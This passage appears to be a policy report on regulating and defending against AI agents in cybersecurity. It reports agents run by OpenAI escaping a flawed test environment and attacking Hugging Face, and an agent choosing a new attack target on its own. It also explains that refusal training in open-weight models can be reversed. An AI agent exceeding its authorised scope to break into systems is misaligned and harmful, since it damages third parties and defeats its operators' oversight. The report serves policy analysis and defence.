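The EU AI Act requires users of "high-risk" systems to assign competent people to oversee the system, to keep its logs for at least six months and to report serious incidents. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the duties will probably not apply to many security agents. The high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, but the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that monitors a power station's network may therefore not be high-risk,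 even though one that controls the station's cooling could be.

Older cybersecurity laws already apply to organizations that use AI agents. Hospitals in New York must limit access to their systems, keep audit trails and report material cybersecurity incidents to the state's health department within 72 hours. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, large hospitals must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of turnover. These rules don't have to mention agents to apply. If an agent locks every nurse out of the medical records, the regulator will want to know why a single account could do that.

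Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a New York regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful AI model can require them to update their risk assessments. A bank may therefore have to reconsider what attackers can do even if it uses no agents and has changed nothing itself.

No regulator appears to have fined anyone specifically for a missing or defective agent guardrail. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and the EU has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models only since August.

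### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office had begun investigating after the attack on Hugging Face and served a subpoena at the end of September.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual protections removed, in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He rejects the popular picture of rogue machines and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also describes similar attacks discovered later, including some on foreign government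 databases that held sensitive health information. According to Bonta, OpenAI then obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These allegations have not been tested at trial.

Bonta relies on two general laws, both much older than SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and Bonta says this was misleading. This looks like the easier claim to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records, and OpenAI has already admitted missing warnings. SB 53 could also enter the case through this law, since a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice.

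The second claim is public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Polluting a river is a traditional example. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments.

California courts have sometimes accepted broad nuisance claims. In 2017, an appeals court upheld liability for companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing its dangers. But in 2021, a trial judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers. Lead paint was already in people's houses, whereas much of the harm Bonta fears has not happened. OpenAI can also say it has repaired the environment that failed. Bonta needs to show a continuing danger, which is presumably one reason the complaint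 gives so much attention to the 80 other incidents.

OpenAI has publicly said that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri also pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. The comparison with other labs may suggest that OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, but if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The comparison also doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls.

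The state wants a court order ending the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money or property, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The method of counting violations can matter more than the amount per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If the court counted misleading statements by how many people received them, a million recipients would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for one defendant alone. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge counted individual deceptive communications about pelvic mesh implants.

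A win for Bonta could establish that a developer's general assurances about safety are enforceable even when they concern internal tests. It could also lead to a court-supervised order requiring particular guardrails, such as isolated networks or live monitoring, which would be a much stronger obligation than anything in SB 53. But a trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts unless a California appeals court upheld it. The parties may also settle, which could produce the same changes at OpenAI but leave the legal questions unresolved for other companies.

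### Liability when nobody gave the order

Laws against hacking were written for people who mean to break in. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent under either law because it has no legal personality.

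An earlier example concerned a testing agent that moves from a client's server to a supplier's, although the supplier never agreed to a test. Who is liable depends on how it got there:

| Why the agent entered the supplier's server | Who may have committed a crime | Whom the supplier could sue |
|---|---|---|
| The tester ordered it, knowing the supplier had not agreed | The tester | The tester and the testing firm |
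| It followed an attacker's hidden instruction | The attacker | The attacker, and the testing firm if its defences were poor |
| It followed the connection on its own | Probably nobody | The testing firm, and perhaps the agent's developer |

The last row, which resembles the Hugging Face case, is the difficult one for prosecutors. OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to attack another company. Ignoring warnings makes an operator look worse, and a prosecutor might argue that anyone who restarts a test while practically certain it will lead to a break-in intends the break-in, but ordinary carelessness would not be enough to prove intent.

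A civil claimant has an easier task because negligence requires no intent. Blaming the software is also becoming a weaker defence. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers a hospital that uses an AI system as well as a developer such as OpenAI. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed.

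Proof may be the bigger obstacle. A victim rarely knows what instructions the agent had or which guardrails were on, and the operator holds the records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by treating software as a product and letting courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. But the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis for a claim.

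### Evidence that a guardrail works

Auditors, standards bodies, government buyers and insurers can demand evidence before anything goes wrong. The evidence they ask for varies widely, and much of it shows only that a guardrail exists.

| Source of pressure | Evidence it demands | Penalties so far |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Yearly outside review of a large developer's safety practices | None, since audits begin in 2028 |
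| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | None yet | None possible |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | None | None possible |
| US military contracts | Assessment against a list of security requirements | Settlements over ordinary cybersecurity, none known over agents |
| Insurance | Answers on an application, sometimes outside tests | A cancelled policy over login security, none known over agents |

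Illinois requires an audit of safety practices, which can mean reading policies and interviewing staff or trying to get past the controls. Testing the controls is much more informative. But even if an auditor stages 50 forbidden actions and the guardrail stops them all, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the guardrail misses fewer than about 6% of such actions (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). An attacker or a persistent agent may also try something the auditor did not test.

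People disagree about who should do this work. The October practices recommend independent external auditors. Johnson reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few obscure research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, when established incident-response firms are available. Those firms have more experience tracing intrusions, but they may have less experience reading thousands of transcripts to work out what an agent was trying to do. Whoever does the work needs the power to choose what to examine, which METR did not fully have when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

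Standards could give auditors specific things to check. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, but it has so far produced nothing a company can pass or fail. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a Top 10 list of the main risks to agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and failures that spread between agents. The list is useful for planning a test, but a company shows very little by saying it "follows" the list. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does offer certification. It mostly covers whether an organisation has a sound process for handling risk, so a certified company can still have a weak sandbox.

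Government buyers have more power because they can refuse to pay. NIST Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements, including least privilege and audit logs. The US military made these binding on suppliers that hold sensitive information by writing them into contracts, and since November 2025 it has been phasing in a certification scheme based on them. A supplier that falsely claims to comply can be sued for fraud. In 2025, the defence company Raytheon and the buyer of one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that they had not met cybersecurity requirements.

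The October practices could also become contract requirements. NSA (2026) describes them as particularly important for defenders of national security systems at the Department of War and its contractors, the people such a clause would bind. But a powerful customer can also demand fewer limits, as the department did with Anthropic.

Insurers have the most direct financial interest in whether guardrails work, but many have excluded AI from coverage instead of testing it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some policies covering company directors and professional services.

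Cyber insurance may also have an unintended gap. Policies often cover losses from unauthorised access, which may not include an agent deleting the wrong records with its own valid credentials. The hospital should ask its insurer about this case and get the answer in writing.

Insurers that do offer cover usually rely on what the customer tells them. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor login. The customer, which had already suffered a ransomware attack, agreed to the cancellation. A hospital could lose its cover in the same way if it wrongly told its insurer that a person approves every high-impact action by its agent. A newer firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties cover for AI agents to a standard and outside testing. Such testing is closer to evidence that a guardrail works, but insurers have few past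 losses from agents to base prices on.

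## Attackers who do not use guarded systems

Audits, contracts and lawsuits can push a company to put guardrails on its own agents, but they have little effect on a criminal who runs copied software on rented machines. Every guardrail described so far has the same limit, because it works only on the system where a provider or deployer installed it.

An attacker can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's supervision. They can take software built for penetration testing, which supplies a harness designed for breaking in. Or they can work through an account that belongs to someone else. Attackers can combine these methods, and the protection that remains depends mostly on where the model runs:

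| Where the model runs | Trained refusals | Classifiers and account monitoring | Limits in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its provider, through a stolen or resold account | In place | In place, but a ban falls on the account's owner | Attacker decides |
| On a hosting company's machines, from open weights | Removable | Only if the host adds them | Attacker decides |
| On the attacker's own machines, from open weights | Removable | None | Attacker decides |

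### The alerts of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack or penetration test. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations.

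According to CISA, attackers now work faster and on a larger scale, so they target more organisations and try more varied attack paths, but their techniques and the vulnerabilities they target have not changed. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) similarly reports that Britain's NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September but that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel".

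There may be exceptions. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers used Cairn while breaching several Asian universities and allegedly discovered a zero-day, a flaw with no patch yet.

Agents could let attackers do more damage by reaching more targets, even if a smaller share of attacks succeed. Suppose a skilled crew could study ten organisations a month and break into two. With agents, the same crew might try 1,000 a month and break into only 5%, or 50 organisations.

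The real number of victims is unknown. CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached with these frameworks. The departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others, have recently disclosed breaches, but that doesn't mean an agent was responsible. Incident-response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, a figure that covers attacks of every kind.

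The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, reports that a developer published ARTEX in July, saying it was for authorised testing, and that attackers were using it by August. Some intrusions went from the choice of a target to privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

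Another campaign affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The FBI's advisory of 13 November describes access to more than 2,250 downstream customers, but the FBI text in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), from 19 November, mentions only attempted sign-ins. It seems safer to claim only that the attackers attempted to sign in.

The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October and, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026), denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The removal didn't end the supply, because copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count from The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) of 8,427 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet between June and late November.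 About 90% of them (7,596) first appeared after the removal. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and nobody can say how many there would have been if the developer had left the original online.

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) also warned about other frameworks and called ARTEX one example of a broader shift.

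According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an exception, which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 analysed in July. The operator sent a single instruction, and the agent then picked a new target itself. Researchers know so much about this case because the agent accidentally exposed its own files. More careful attackers are harder to study, so published cases may not be typical.

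### Which models the frameworks use

ARTEX has no model of its own, so it uses whichever one the user connects. The FBI lists closed models, including Claude and GPT, as well as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. In the attackers' copies that analysts have examined, Chinese models are the most common and DeepSeek's Flash family dominates. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" in such work. CISA doesn't say which models the other four frameworks use. NCSC mentions "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", so some attackers probably still use hosted models through resellers.

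If the FBI is right about the attackers' reasons, guardrails on closed models push some attackers towards unguarded models. The benefit is modest if those attackers then carry out the same attacks with slightly weaker models.

Price may matter just as much. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. An attacker with thousands of potential targets could easily be better off with the cheaper model.

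The FBI doesn't say whether the attackers ran DeepSeek's models themselves or paid a company to run them. If they paid a company, it could have monitored the traffic and closed their accounts.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a length of time. They test an open-weight model, find the closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. AISI has published two such measurements. The research group Epoch AI made its own estimate using an index of cyber ability. Lee and Barry (2026) describe it in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

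| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
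| AISI, new simulated networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests showed open models trailing the leading closed models by six to ten months. In July 2026, AISI could not predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model has now done so.

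The evidence that Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking is fairly thin. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, since Kimi's true success rate on the small network could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks also had no active defenders.

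Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hard AISI network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into every time. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). When closed models are improving quickly, a gap of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

The gap also varies by skill. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was far behind the leading US models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's leading closed models in 2027. If it is right, the adaptation buffer for those closed models will run out that year.

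### How durable the safeguards are

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up its classifiers, account monitoring and bans, which all require control over access. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain. AISI says that people who have the weights can often easily reverse refusal training.

In recent tests, models made few refusals for an attacker to reverse. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, which hardly slowed the testers. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, even though the institute had neither modified nor jailbroken it.

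Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately weakened this skill before publishing the weights. In principle, this is harder to undo than a refusal, because a user has to train the missing skill back in. But the weakened model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. The change may have made K3.1 Pro worse at writing exploits without much affecting its ability to carry out a long attack. AISI's comparison doesn't show how the model would have performed without the change.

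Developers also can't recall an open-weight model after finding a flaw in its safeguards. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi, but people can keep using the copies they already have. By contrast, when someone jailbroke Fable 5, Anthropic could add a classifier for every user at once.

### The case for open models and public testing tools

The features that make open-weight models hard to police also make them useful to defenders. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so logs containing patients' names never leave the building. It can also adapt the model to its network, and no provider can change or withdraw it. The risk of losing access to a provider's model became concrete in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos.

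The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models. Cisco has released open-weight models, called Antares, that look for vulnerabilities in code.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Both arguments have some merit, because a working defence can spread as easily as an attack, but only to organisations with people who can install it.

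Public testing tools raise the same issue. Security teams use software like ARTEX to find weaknesses before attackers do, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents against ten professional testers on a live university network. The paper's own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, though agents raised more false alarms. A small organisation that could not afford a human tester might be able to pay for an agent.

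Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and has defended them, wrote in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. He expected more incidents, with risk accelerating rather than changing suddenly. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) revisited this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stands by it but admits to being nervous about it. The November alerts make "more or less fine" harder to defend, since they describe attackers using cheap open models against banks and governments. They also describe faster versions of familiar attacks, which is roughly what he predicted.

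### Staged release of open weights

A developer could offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot planned this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, launching its service on 24 October and promising the weights by 4 November. Outside testers could use the gap to look for dangerous abilities, and software makers could use the model to find flaws in their own software before criminals had a copy.

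A delay of eleven days is too short for much of this. AISI published its results on 8 December, about a month after the weights came out. A delay of several months would be more useful, but it would also keep the model from defenders who need to run it privately, and a rival might release a similar one in the meantime.

It is also unclear who would impose a delay. The Next Web reported in August that a new voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' cyber risk did not yet appear to cover open models. Even a binding American rule would have little direct effect on a developer in Beijing.

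### Duties on hosting and cloud companies

The largest open models are difficult to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone take 1.4 terabytes and require 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most criminals would have to rent such machines or pay someone else to run the model, which gives hosting companies a chance to check who their customers are and cut off those who attack people.

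The CISA and FBI warnings don't propose any such duty. The US Commerce Department proposed a related one in January 2024, which would require American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and someone doing it would be much harder to identify.

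A hosting company knows who was renting an internet address when it was used in an attack, and the victim does not. The FBI warns that the address may later pass to a harmless customer, so a victim who blocks it may block the wrong person.

Privacy is the main objection to duties on hosts, since inspecting customers' work would remove a major reason for running a model privately. Attackers could also rent from a less careful company abroad or use someone else's account, and they may not always need to rent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. If that continues, duties on hosts would slow the spread of a given ability by about a year at most.

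### Limits on distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It can let a developer of open-weight models catch up more cheaply, so American companies restrict it in their terms. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

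Providers could limit distillation by looking for accounts that collect huge numbers of answers, but a rival can spread its requests over many accounts, just as an attacker can. People disagree about how much difference limiting it would make. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

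The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits. That would make sense, because a rival can't copy answers that the stronger model's safeguards block. If so, stricter limits on distillation might slow open models' progress in hacking even less than their general progress. Such limits would also do nothing about models already in circulation.

### Defences at the target

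CISA aims its advice almost entirely at the organisations that attackers target. It tells them to put fewer systems on the internet, install the most urgent patches quickly, use login methods that resist phishing, give every account as little access as possible and segment their networks. It also tells them to keep logs where an intruder can't alter them, watch for sudden bursts of activity, and rehearse their response. Specific people should have authority to carry out containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested.

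CISA can't change the software on an attacker's machine, and it often won't know which model the attacker used. But an attacker can't directly reach a system that isn't on the internet, whether they use Claude or DeepSeek. Because the techniques are familiar, existing defences can still stop them. In one intrusion described by the FBI, security software on the victim's machines blocked an attempt to reach the servers that control the network. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, better defences that cut the attackers' success rate from 5% to 1% would reduce victims from 50 to 10.

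Prevention matters more when attacks are fast. The frameworks are noisy and often set off alarms, but an attacker may finish before anyone acts. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports that Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems recommends "defensive minimalism", which means exposing only what people need for their work. He also argues that small organisations can no longer count on being overlooked. Skilled attackers used to focus on valuable targets, but agents make it cheap to examine everyone's forgotten websites.

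Even customers who patch quickly are exposed between the time a fix becomes public and the time they receive the update, and only the software's maker can shorten that interval. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and to prepare to detect and contain them as well.

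Many organisations will struggle to follow this advice. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. Thomas and others want the US government to pay for shared round-the-clock monitoring and regional response teams. Most of the people Zurier quotes sell security products or services, so they stand to gain from more spending, but a utility with a handful of IT staff can't watch its network all night.

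Guardrails are therefore necessary for safety only in a limited sense. A hospital needs them to run its own agent safely, but it would face the same attackers even if it had no agents. Guardrails at the big providers help the hospital indirectly, by making some attackers settle for weaker models and giving it a few months to prepare for attacks that use stronger ones. When money is short, the hospital should probably start with controls that limit both its own agent and an intruder's, such as separate network segments.
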